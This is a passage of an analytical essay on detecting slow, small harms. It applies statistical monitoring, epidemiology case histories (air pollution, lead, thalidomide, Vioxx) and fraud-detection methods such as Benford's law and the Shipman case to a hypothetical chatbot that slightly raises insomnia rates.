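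Regularly updating the baseline can hide a slow harm. Suppose insomnia climbs from 5.0% to 5.1% over five years as the chatbot spreads, and each year staff reset the expected count to the previous year's average. Each reset absorbs the earlier rise into the baseline, so the chart has only about one year's rise to detect, which is 2.5 cases a week, or a tenth of a standard deviation. According to JMP, the standard CUSUM takes 349 periods on average to signal a shift that small, compared with 465 when nothing has changed.

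Keeping an old baseline carries the opposite risk, because every other change in sleep or diagnosis then counts as harm from the chatbot. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) measured the same problem in health records from the 2009 swine flu vaccination campaign, using 93 outcomes that the vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe. Comparing vaccinated people with the previous year's rates produced false alarms for 28% of the outcomes they could analyse, when the rate should have been 5%. Comparing the four weeks after vaccination with other periods in the same person's life lowered the false alarm rate to 4.3%.

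More data would not have solved the problem. In a simulation with no true effect, Schuemie and colleagues found that larger samples only made the wrong answer more precise. Their remedy is to measure the bias using outcomes that the exposure cannot cause. If chatbot users also had 2% more appendicitis than non-users, a 2% excess of insomnia would be unconvincing. Correcting for the bias often makes a true effect easier to miss, however. Another option is to compare people with themselves at different times, but this works best for effects that appear quickly, and chronic insomnia may take months to develop.

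### Errors in measuring exposure

Researchers often have to ask people how much they use a chatbot. The highest of the six levels on a scale in *Living with AI Companions* (2026) is more than three hours a day, so it groups someone who chats for four hours with someone who chats for ten. People's estimates are also poor. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of self-reports of screen time came within 5% of the time logged by the device. Facebook users overestimate their time on the site but underestimate their number of visits, according to research cited in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025).

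Such errors usually make an effect look smaller. Suppose a study with equal groups wrongly labels 20% of users as non-users and 20% of non-users as users, regardless of whether they sleep badly. Insomnia then affects 5.08% of the people labelled as users and 5.02% of those labelled as non-users. The difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06 percentage points, and the study needs 2.1 million people per group instead of 750,000 to detect it. The European Food Safety Authority warns in its *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* that this shrinkage is of particular concern for weak associations. A study may therefore seem to show that a product is safe only because the researchers measured its use badly.

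But the true effect is not always larger than the estimate. People who sleep badly may search their memories for a cause and report more late-night use than they had. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* notes another exception: if the same questionnaire asks about both exposure and outcome, the errors in the two can be linked.

Random errors that hide part of an effect among individuals can exaggerate it when researchers compare whole towns, as *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains. Suppose 10% of people in one town and 50% in another use the chatbot. With the same 20% errors as before, a survey would find 26% and 50%. The measured gap in use shrinks from 40 points to 24, while the gap in insomnia stays the same. A researcher would therefore attribute the same difference in insomnia to a smaller difference in use, and estimate the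 effect at 0.17 percentage points when the truth is 0.10.

### Nobody left unexposed

Every comparison so far needs people who do not use the chatbot, and they become scarce as use spreads. Even with unlimited data on users, the formula requires about 370,000 non-users. Those who remain might be much older than the users or have no internet access, which would make them a poor comparison. Some would also be exposed indirectly, because a chatbot that keeps a user awake may also keep the user's partner awake.

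Researchers could compare heavy users with light ones, but the difference in harm would be smaller and so harder to detect. If light use does half as much harm as heavy use, the difference falls to 0.05 points and the study needs about 3 million people per group. Researchers could also use a staggered launch, in which some regions receive the product months before others, but this would detect only harms that appear before the last region receives it. A comparison group is even harder to find for gradual disempowerment, because a country whose firms use no AI would still trade with countries whose firms do.

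The product may change before a monitor can detect the harm. A CUSUM that takes 38 weeks on average to raise an alarm will usually miss a harm that one update introduces and another removes three months later. Pooling the versions provides more data but assumes that they all do the same harm. Restarting the chart with each version discards the evidence accumulated so far. A partial solution, designed for factories restarting a machine after a repair, is to start the running total at half the alarm threshold (h/2) instead of zero. This shortens the average wait to detect a shift of half a standard deviation from 38 periods to 29, but false alarms come every 430 periods on average instead of every 465. It helps only if the effect is already present at the restart. A patient might also receive a diagnosis long after the company has withdrawn the version responsible.

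### Too many alarms

Nobody knows in advance that the chatbot affects sleep, so staff might monitor every outcome they can, but this produces many false findings. If they test 1,000 outcomes at the 5% level and the chatbot affects none of them, they should expect about 50 false findings. With 1,000 separate CUSUM charts at the standard settings, they would get about 112 false alarms a year. Dividing the 5% among the 1,000 outcomes would keep the overall risk of a false finding at 5%, but it would raise the 1.96 in the sample-size formula to 4.06, and detecting the insomnia would then take 2.3 million people per group.

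Looking at the same outcome repeatedly causes a similar problem. A researcher who applies the ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points as data accumulate has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. MaxSPRT prevents this by setting a stricter limit before monitoring begins. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most such methods assume data from earlier looks stay unchanged. But health records often change, because clinics correct old entries and add late ones.

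Even a well-run system produces mostly false alarms. Davis reports that the vaccine project investigated ten signals over three years. One led to a change in national vaccine policy, and the other nine had other explanations, mostly data errors, coding changes or differences between the groups. That workload is tolerable for a team that tracks a few outcomes per vaccine. The project's record is weaker evidence that anyone could find the insomnia, because one of its main successes was finding that a combined childhood vaccine doubled the risk of seizures compared with separate injections, a far larger effect than a 2% rise.

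### Choosing the alarm before launch

A threshold works well for detecting a sudden, large shift, such as a faulty update that doubles the number of conversations a safety filter flags. Detecting a small, lasting shift requires accumulating evidence over time, using a fixed baseline and an outcome chosen in advance. Operators often run both threshold and cumulative charts on the same figures, because threshold charts detect large shifts sooner and cumulative charts detect small ones sooner.

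For the chatbot, someone would have to choose new diagnoses of chronic insomnia as the outcome and a relative risk of 1.02 as the effect worth detecting. They would have to estimate the baseline using only years before the product spread. They would also need figures from people or regions with less exposure, to correct for trends in sleep and diagnosis. Most of these choices can wait until somebody suspects a problem, though waiting leads to more false alarms. But if nobody recorded how people slept before the chatbot became popular, no later study can measure it.

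## How epidemiology found slow harms from pollution and medicines

In the 1970s researchers at Harvard began recording the health and smoking habits of about 8,000 Americans. Their main finding, published in 1993, was that people in cities with dirtier air died sooner. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades while scientists argued about whether small amounts of lead hurt children, and the painkiller Vioxx was on the market for five years before its maker withdrew it. Dirty air, lead and Vioxx all did harm by making common misfortunes slightly or moderately more common, as the chatbot does in the insomnia example.

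### The Six Cities study

Dockery, Pope and colleagues (1993), in *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities*, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. Participants answered questions about smoking, education and weight when they joined, and a monitor in each city measured fine particles (less than 2.5 micrometres across). The death rate in the most polluted city, adjusted for smoking and other risks, was 1.26 times the rate in the least polluted one (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.47). Smoking had a stronger effect than pollution.

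Steubenville, Ohio, the dirtiest city, had a higher death rate than Portage, Wisconsin, the cleanest, and two findings suggest that differences between their residents unrelated to air don't fully explain the gap. According to Monforton (2012), the death rate was 31% higher in Steubenville before any adjustment, so adjusting for the known differences removed only a small part of the gap. The extra deaths also came from lung cancer and from heart and lung disease, while deaths from all other causes together showed no link with pollution. If Steubenville's residents had simply been poorer or less careful, we would expect them to die more often of other causes too.

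But the study covered only six cities and used the same pollution reading for everyone in a city, so some unmeasured difference between the cities could still have explained the result. A much larger study made that less likely. *Particulate air pollution as a predictor of mortality in a prospective study* (Pope and colleagues, 1995) followed more than 550,000 adults whom the American Cancer Society had recruited, and found a death rate 1.17 times as high in the areas with the most fine particles as in those with the least.

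The dispute became political in 1997, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used both studies to justify new limits on fine particles. Critics in Congress and industry demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute, which typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from vehicle and engine makers, to organise an independent check. *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) had access to the data, audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculation, getting 1.28 compared with the original 1.26.

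The team then tested whether the result held when they changed the analysis. Adding variables such as marital status and physical activity made little difference. Accounting for the fall in particle levels during the study weakened the association substantially, though it remained statistically significant. In the larger study, adding sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, to the analysis also weakened the link with fine particles. The reanalysis strengthened the case that polluted air shortens lives, but it left more doubt about which pollutant is responsible, and the team concluded that there might be more than one.

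Lepeule, Laden and colleagues (2012), in *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality*, extended the follow-up to 2009, by which time more than half the participants had died. Each extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air was associated with a 14% higher death rate. Results varied in other groups. The review *Long-term air pollution exposure and cardio-respiratory mortality* lists a 6% increase in a longer follow-up of the American Cancer Society's participants, and an early German result whose confidence interval ran from a 9% decrease to a 37% increase.

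In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual PM2.5 limit from 12 to 9 micrograms. Under President Trump the agency asked a court to strike down its own rule, arguing in part that its previous leaders had failed to consider the cost to businesses. The court refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). Officials still have to designate the areas that exceed the limit, and the deadline is 2027 (Jones, 2026, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*).

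If Lepeule and colleagues are right about the 14%, moving from 12 to 9 micrograms lowers the death rate by about 4%. That is a relative risk of 1.04, not much larger than the chatbot's 1.02, and a study of six cities could never have detected it directly. The researchers measured a larger effect by comparing cities with very different air, then inferred the smaller effect by assuming that risk rises in a straight line. Their data fitted a straight line down to about 8 micrograms. Researchers studying a chatbot could measure harm among very heavy users and use it to estimate the harm among moderate ones, but they would first have to show that harm rises in proportion to use.

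### Lead and organised denial

Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in the United States in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. Some workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year, so the danger of large amounts was clear. The long dispute was about the small amounts that almost everyone absorbed, and for decades scientists paid by the industry did much of the research.

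To study small amounts of lead, researchers had to measure how much a child had taken in over several years. The psychiatrist and paediatrician Herbert Needleman used milk teeth, which store lead as they grow. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (Needleman et al., 1979) compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. The high-lead children did worse on an intelligence test and on measures of attention and speech processing, and none of 39 other variables explained the differences. The laboratory staff who analysed the teeth did not know the children's histories, according to Environmental Health News' *Reflections upon the death of a hero*.

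The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, estimates the difference at about four IQ points. No parent or teacher could notice that in one child, who might have scored the same anyway, but the effect is much easier to see in a population. If IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of children score below 70. If every child's score fell by four points, that share would rise to 4.2%, nearly doubling the number of children who need a great deal of help.

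Needleman's critics accused him of skewing the results. Education Week (1992) reported that by April 1992 a team at his own university, Pittsburgh, was investigating the 1979 study at the request of the National Institutes of Health, and that Needleman had sued both institutions. One complaint concerned 100 children he had left out of the analysis. Joel Schwartz, a scientist at the EPA, put them back in, added other variables and found the conclusions still held. The federal Office of Research Integrity eventually found no scientific misconduct, according to a summary in *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (LEAD Action News, 1994).

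Two accounts by Needleman's supporters describe a campaign behind these complaints. The article in Environmental Health News mentions hired investigators and expensive consultants who combed through his files, and The Pump Handle, a public health blog, describes legal and public relations attacks from the lead industry. The official finding and Schwartz's reanalysis are better evidence than these accounts that the study was sound, though neither shows who organised the attacks.

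It was reasonable to ask why Needleman had excluded 100 children, and to ask for an independent check of the Six Cities data. Honest critics and an industry that wants to delay regulation can ask the same questions, but they are easier to tell apart once someone has answered. An honest critic will accept a good answer or explain what is wrong with it, while someone who wants delay will move on to another objection. A company can also postpone an answer by refusing access to the data, and the public then cannot tell which kind of critic it is dealing with.

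The United States started to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, before Needleman published his results in 1979, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. It banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after leaded petrol first went on sale. Leaded petrol was cheap, and refineries had to change how they made fuel, so denial cannot explain all of that delay.

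### Thalidomide and Vioxx

Doctors discovered thalidomide's harm much faster. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently linked it to severely shortened or missing limbs in newborns. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug that November, within days of Lenz's warning becoming public. By the usual estimate, thalidomide harmed at least 10,000 children.

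The defect was so rare that most doctors would never see a case. When Lenz came across several, he knew something unusual had happened and could ask the mothers what they had taken. He did not need a control group of thousands because almost no babies were normally born with the defect. Even so, the drug had been on sale for four years, so a striking defect did not guarantee a quick response.

Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis that Merck sold from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks. In studies of patients who took older painkillers or none, about 8 to 12 in every 1,000 had a heart attack each year. If Vioxx doubled that risk, a doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see roughly one heart attack a year instead of one every two years. Many of the patients were in their sixties or seventies, when a heart attack would not be surprising, so the doctor would have no reason to report it.

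| | Thalidomide | Vioxx |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | 1957 to 1961 | 1999 to 2004 |
| Main harm | Severe limb defects | Heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths |
| Frequency without the drug | Almost never | About 8 to 12 per 1,000 patients a year |
| Estimated cases | At least 10,000 worldwide | 88,000 to 140,000 in the US |
| Found by | Individual doctors | Randomised trials, with support from patient records |

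The first strong sign that Vioxx caused heart attacks came from a trial published in 2000. Patients on a high dose of the drug had five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, and Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen protected the heart. For that to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks. Several later studies of patient records found no protection, although others found some.

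The question stayed open until researchers compared Vioxx with a placebo in a trial to find out whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. They followed 2,586 patients for up to three years, and 45 of those on Vioxx had cardiovascular events such as heart attacks, compared with 25 of those on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, nearly four years after the first warning.

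Soon after the withdrawal of Vioxx, other researchers published an analysis that combined earlier trials, all sponsored by the manufacturer. They counted 52 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 12 in the control groups, according to a summary in *Tips from Other Journals*. The relative risk ranged from 1.04 to 2.93 depending on what the control group took, so anyone who looked only at the comparison that gave 1.04 might have thought the drug was safe.

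The estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease comes from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration and the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente. They assumed that the standard dose of Vioxx doubled the risk and the high dose multiplied it by five, as in two of Merck's trials. In their own analysis of patient records, Vioxx multiplied the risk by about 1.5 at the standard dose and 3.6 at the high dose, compared with a similar drug. Using those figures would reduce the estimate to roughly 48,000 to 77,000. The lower figure is still several times the usual estimate for thalidomide.

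Incident reporting for AI relies on people noticing unusual harms, as they did with thalidomide. It can work well when a system causes something strange enough that a doctor, user or journalist asks what happened. But individual reports could not reveal the harm from Vioxx, even though it roughly doubled the risk of a common event. The chatbot in the insomnia example raises the risk by only 2%, so a reporting system is even less likely to flag it, however carefully people file reports. Counting reports helps only if someone also knows how many people used the product and how many cases to expect without it.

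### Small risks to many people

In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that a small risk to many people can cause more cases than a large risk to a few. His example was Down's syndrome. In the figures he used, mothers aged 40 or over were about twenty times as likely as mothers under 30 to have a baby with the condition. But of every 100,000 births, about 78,000 were to mothers under 30 and only about 1,000 to mothers aged 40 or over, so the younger group had about 55 affected babies and the older group about 14.

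An AI company that protects only its most vulnerable users could therefore miss most of the harm. Suppose the chatbot gives insomnia to 20% of the 10,000 users who depend on it most. Protecting all of them would prevent only 2,000 of the 100,000 cases it causes each year. These users would also be the most likely to appear in news stories, because each faces a large risk. However, Rose's argument depends on how the risk is spread. If all the harm fell on one million susceptible users, protecting that group would prevent all of it.

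A measure that helps a whole population usually offers little to each person in it, which Rose called the prevention paradox. If the company switched the chatbot off at midnight, it would prevent insomnia in only one of every 1,000 users. That user would never know they had benefited, and many of the others would complain.

Rose also explained why the harm from a universal exposure is hard to detect. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers who compared people with and without lung cancer would find no difference in smoking. They would find differences in susceptibility and might conclude that the disease was genetic. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing whole populations, or the same population at different times. The Six Cities researchers had to compare whole cities because neighbours breathe much the same air.

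### When an association is a cause

Even a reliable difference between users and non-users would not show that the chatbot caused it. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who with Richard Doll had helped link smoking to lung cancer, faced the same problem with workplace dusts and chemicals. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), he proposed nine aspects of an association to consider before deciding that it is causal.

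| Viewpoint | What to ask | One of Hill's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the relative risk? | Smokers died of lung cancer nine to ten times as often as non-smokers |
| Consistency | Do different people and methods find it? | 36 inquiries had linked smoking to lung cancer |
| Specificity | Is it limited to certain people and diseases? | Nickel refiners had excess cancers of the lung and nose only |
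| Temporality | Which came first? | A diet may cause a disease, or early disease may change the diet |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? | Lung cancer deaths rose with cigarettes smoked per day |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Nobody could explain why chimney sweeps got cancer, but they did |
| Coherence | Does it fit other known facts? | Smoking and lung cancer had increased together |
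| Experiment | Does removing the cause reduce the harm? | Reduce the dust in a workshop and see |
| Analogy | Has something similar done similar harm? | After thalidomide, slighter evidence against another drug might be enough |

Hill said that none of his nine viewpoints was indispensable, and he did not mean them as a checklist. Later writers often make an exception for timing, which is sensible because a cause cannot come after its effect. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* (2026) attributes that exception to Hill, but his text does not contain it.

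Four of the viewpoints are especially useful for a claim about chatbots and insomnia. Strength of association comes first on Hill's list because a hidden factor has to be powerful to produce a large difference. To explain away a tenfold excess of lung cancer among smokers, a critic would have to find a factor very closely tied to smoking, which should be easy to spot. Almost any difference between chatbot users and non-users, such as users being slightly more anxious or working slightly later, could explain a relative risk of 1.02. The association across all chatbot users would therefore be too weak to be good evidence of causation, though it might be strong enough within a susceptible group whose relative risk was 3. Hill also warned against dismissing a cause merely because the association looks slight.

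A company's logs record the minute of every message, but not when a user began to sleep badly. People often see a doctor only after months of poor sleep, and they may have started talking to a chatbot during those months because they were awake. A researcher who compared the logs with the date of diagnosis would see chatbot use first and insomnia second, even if the insomnia had come first. To get the order right, the researcher would have to ask people about their sleep before they started using the product and keep asking afterwards.

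Dose-response, which Hill called the biological gradient, has a similar weakness. Among the British doctors in figures Hill cited, yearly lung cancer deaths per 1,000 were 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.57 for light smokers, 1.39 for moderate smokers and 2.27 for heavy smokers. An equally smooth rise in insomnia with hours of chatbot use would be less convincing. People who can't sleep have more time to chat, so insomnia could produce the same pattern even if chatbots didn't cause it. Trials that assign people different amounts of use avoid this problem. Hours may also be the wrong measure of dose if people are kept awake by how upsetting a conversation is rather than how long it lasts.

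Hill noted that experiments could provide the strongest evidence. The company could switch off late-night notifications for a randomly chosen half of its users and compare how the two halves slept. With 100 million users it would have enough people, but it would need their consent and a way to measure insomnia. The test could still miss a real effect, because users might move to a competitor's chatbot at midnight and chronic insomnia might persist long after its cause had gone.

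The air pollution findings show that a weak association can hold up despite all this. A ratio of 1.26 is far below the figures for smoking and lung cancer, but other studies found similar effects, and death rates rose with the level of particles. Later, a fall in pollution provided something close to an experiment. Life expectancy in 211 US counties rose by about 2.7 years between 1980 and 2000, and cleaner air probably accounted for about 0.8 years of that, as Dockery said in the Harvard School of Public Health's *Landmark air pollution study turns 20* (2014). Medicine and smoking habits also changed in those years, so the 0.8-year estimate depends on separating their effects from those of cleaner air.

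Hill thought the evidence needed for action should depend on the consequences of being wrong. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they liked. By that standard, modest evidence might justify turning off a chatbot's late-night notifications, but taking the chatbot away from 100 million people would require much stronger evidence.

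### What carries over to AI

AI researchers could measure exposure much better than the Harvard team did. The Six Cities study had one monitor per city, so two people in the same city counted as equally exposed even if one lived beside a main road. When the monitors stopped in the 1980s, the researchers estimated fine particles from other pollution readings and from visibility. A chatbot company has logs of how long each account was active and what the user and the chatbot wrote. These logs are incomplete, because people share accounts and use several chatbots, but they are far more detailed than anything epidemiologists had for air pollution.

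Companies hold those logs, and outsiders cannot set up their own monitors. Harvard also kept its participants' records confidential, and critics attacked the study as "secret science", according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. Conversations with a chatbot may be even more private than medical records, so a company could have both a good reason and a selfish one to refuse access. The Health Effects Institute offers a partial model. Both sides funded it, an independent panel chose the analysts, and the analysts worked on the original data without publishing anyone's records. The model is only partial because Harvard requested the reanalysis, and a company that expects bad results might not.

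AI products also change quickly. A chatbot may run on several different models in one year, whereas a Vioxx tablet contained the same drug in 2004 as in 1999. Polluted air changed too, with the share of sulphate in the particles falling substantially during the Six Cities follow-up, but Lepeule and colleagues saw no clear trend in the effect on death rates. Long studies can therefore still be useful when an exposure changes, provided that the cause of the harm stays much the same. Late-night chatbot use in general might meet that condition, but a fault in one version would not.

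Outcome data is the hardest part of these studies to reproduce for AI. The Six Cities researchers could find out who had died, and of what, by searching the National Death Index, a US register that started in 1979. Insomnia appears in medical records only if people see a doctor about it, and no register records whether people's judgement has worsened or they have stopped thinking for themselves. Lead is a closer precedent because Needleman had to test the children himself, though he could use an intelligence test that psychologists already accepted. Researchers who want to know whether years of AI advice weaken judgement would need a test of comparable quality, and would have to give it more than once, starting before people came to rely on the advice.

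## How long fraud stays hidden and how it is found

Fraud is slow and deniable by design. A fraudster can forge documents, keep each theft small and learn which figures the auditors check, whereas polluted air does not change when researchers start to measure it. The record of fraud cases therefore shows how well detection works against someone who adapts to it.

### The frauds that investigators find

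The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys fraud examiners every two years about people who steal from or cheat the organisations they work for. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median time to detection was 12 months, and the median loss was $104,000. A third were detected within six months, with a median loss of $40,000. The 5% that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1.1 million.

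| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by the police | 2% | 24 months |

More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers. These people often know things that the accounts don't show, such as that nobody did the work billed on an invoice. The median fraud lasted 11 months in organisations with a hotline or another formal channel for tips, compared with 17 months elsewhere. Part of that gap may exist because organisations with hotlines are better run in other ways.

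The 3% figure for automated monitoring does not show that it works badly, because some of the organisations had no such system, and a system that blocks a fraud on the first attempt may leave no case for an examiner to report. The frauds that monitoring caught had run for only 7 months, but they may have been easier to catch.

A larger problem is that the survey includes only frauds that somebody found. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and the survey counted it only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. Choosing the largest case probably raises the median loss, and leaving out undetected frauds makes detection look faster than it is. If examiners found 33 of 100 frauds after a median of 12 months and never found the other 67, a survey like this would still report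 a median of 12 months.

### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

The figure of 33 in that example comes from *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), which estimated that only about a third of frauds at large US public companies normally come to light. The estimate relies on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of these companies in 2001, when the scandal over its client Enron broke. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who were afraid of missing another Enron. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also had reason to examine Andersen's former clients closely. The paper counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the companies could not have changed their behaviour in anticipation of this scrutiny.

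If fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former clients, then

share normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

For example, if investigators exposed old frauds at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, the share would be one third. The actual best estimate was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). Dyck and colleagues used this to calculate that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. That figure covers alleged fraud, because the companies settled before any court ruled on whether they had intended to deceive.

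The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, although Andersen may have been a lax auditor. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients did not look more fraudulent on any of them. The estimate also assumes that intense scrutiny exposed all of the clients' fraud, which is harder to defend because some was probably missed. If so, the share of fraud normally detected would be below a third, so Dyck and colleagues describe their estimate of hidden fraud as a lower bound. There could also be an error in the opposite direction, because nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections to accounts that they would once have accepted as a matter of judgement. This would make ordinary detection look worse than it was. The estimated share detected also depends on the definition of fraud,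 ranging from 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed to 0.52 for cases in which the US financial regulator, the SEC, took action.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), an earlier study by the same researchers, examined the reported cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in exposing fraud, and detection did not rely on the obvious candidates, such as investors, auditors and the SEC. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a reward.

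### Searching the records without a tip

Auditors who have no informant can search the accounts for patterns that honest business seldom produces. One method uses Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers. The expected share of numbers that start with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers have 1 as their first digit, and the share falls steadily to 4.6% for 9, according to a fraud alert from the Arizona Auditor General (2019). Journal of Accountancy's *I've Got Your Number* (1999) explains the pattern with an investment fund that grows by 10% a year. The fund takes 7.3 years to grow from $100 million to $200 million, during which its value starts with 1. It takes only 1.1 years to grow from $900 million to $1 billion, during which its value starts with 9. The law does not hold for numbers with a built-in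 minimum or maximum, such as hourly wages, or for assigned numbers, such as bank account numbers.

Invented numbers tend not to follow Benford's law. In 1993 a manager in the Arizona State Treasurer's office was convicted of trying to defraud the state of nearly $2 million with 23 cheques to a bogus supplier. More than 90% of the amounts started with 7, 8 or 9. Benford's law predicts 15.5%, or about four of the 23.

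A fraudster who knows Benford's law can choose first digits in the proportions it predicts. Kazemitabar (2021), in *Double-Crossing Benford's Law*, shows how to construct a manipulated list that complies, and notes a suggestion that a perfect fit might itself be suspicious. Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025), in *Robust inference under Benford's law*, designed tests that also use the later digits, which someone who fakes the first digit may neglect. Customs declarations by traders whom investigators in one EU country already suspected passed a first-digit test but looked highly suspicious on the new tests. Such a result cannot prove fabrication, so Barabesi and colleagues treat it as a reason to look more closely. A better-informed trader could fake the later digits too. *Discussion on Benford's Law and its Application* notes that testing against Benford's law would miss a single theft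 or a few altered entries, because they barely change the overall pattern.

Auditors can also compare people who do similar work. Suppose the shops in a chain lose an average of 2% of their stock to breakage and theft, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. A manager who reports losing 4% is five standard deviations above the average, so auditors are likely to investigate. A manager who knows about the comparison can avoid notice by stealing only enough to bring the figure to 2.5%, or by transferring to a shop where losses are high for innocent reasons. The comparison also fails if most managers steal, because the average then includes the theft.

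A third method adds up amounts that are each too small to attract attention. Suppose a bank has to report any transfer above $10,000, and a customer moves $90,000 in ten transfers of $9,000. No single transfer triggers a report, but the bank will notice if it adds up each customer's transfers over a month. The customer could then have ten friends send $9,000 each, and the bank would have to add up transfers by recipient instead. If the money went to several recipients at different banks, no bank would have all the records.

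The Journal of Accountancy describes a bank fraud in which detection depended on how auditors grouped the records. Staff could write off credit card debts of up to $5,000. Auditors examined the first two digits of the write-offs and found far too many that started with 49, most of them between $4,800 and $4,999. Sorting the write-offs by officer showed that one man was responsible for most of these. His friends had been applying for cards and running up balances just under the limit, which he then wrote off. In a list of cardholders, each friend would have looked like one more person who hadn't paid.

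### Harold Shipman

The murders by Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Greater Manchester, were also a long series of events that each looked ordinary. The Shipman Inquiry, led by the judge Janet Smith, found that he had killed at least 215 patients over 24 years. It later examined his years as a junior doctor and raised the total to about 250, according to the Health Foundation, a British charity. Most of the victims were older women, whose deaths surprised few people.

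The existing checks examined one death at a time, and nobody routinely compared death rates between family doctors. A doctor certified the cause of death, a second doctor signed another form before a cremation, and a coroner investigated deaths that were referred. Shipman certified many of his victims' deaths himself, and the second doctor relied heavily on what he had written. The inquiry concluded that these arrangements had neither deterred nor detected him.

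Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a practice across the road, eventually made the comparison by hand. Doctors at her practice countersigned Shipman's cremation forms. The Shipman Inquiry's *Second Report* (2003) describes how she told the coroner in March 1998 that Shipman had signed 16 cremation forms in three months, while her own practice, with about three times as many patients, had had 14 deaths. At her practice's rate, Shipman would have had about five deaths, and the 16 did not include patients who had died in hospital or been buried. She also reported that many of the dead were elderly women found at home, fully dressed, who had not seemed ill.

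The detective who investigated Shipman did not understand why the death rates mattered. He asked for help from a medical adviser at the health authority, who knew and respected Shipman. The adviser looked through 14 patients' records. Thirteen of the patients were women, and Shipman had been present around the time of death in ten cases, but the adviser saw nothing unusual in this. Nobody had told him about the death rates. The police closed the investigation in April, and Shipman killed three more people before his arrest that year. The Shipman Inquiry concluded that a proper investigation would probably have saved them. An investigation into the death of Kathleen Grundy, whose will Shipman had forged, finally led to his conviction.

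To find out when routine monitoring would have caught Harold Shipman, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a sequential test, closely related to the cumulative sum chart, to deaths among his patients aged 65 and over. The test would have raised an alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whom they compared him with. He killed most of his victims between those dates. Even the earlier alarm would have come late, since a woman he killed in January 1986 was his 65th victim, according to Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*. They also stress that detection in 1985 was possible only in theory, because nobody had data on family doctors' death rates.

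The Shipman inquiry commissioned a team at Imperial College London to assess whether routine monitoring of deaths among family doctors' patients was feasible. The team linked official records for 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors even after adjustment for patients' ages, so the team allowed for unmeasured differences between patients and for the number of doctors it was testing. Twelve doctors still crossed the alarm limit. One was Shipman, and the other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. At the same rate, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged nearly 300 innocent doctors over those seven years.

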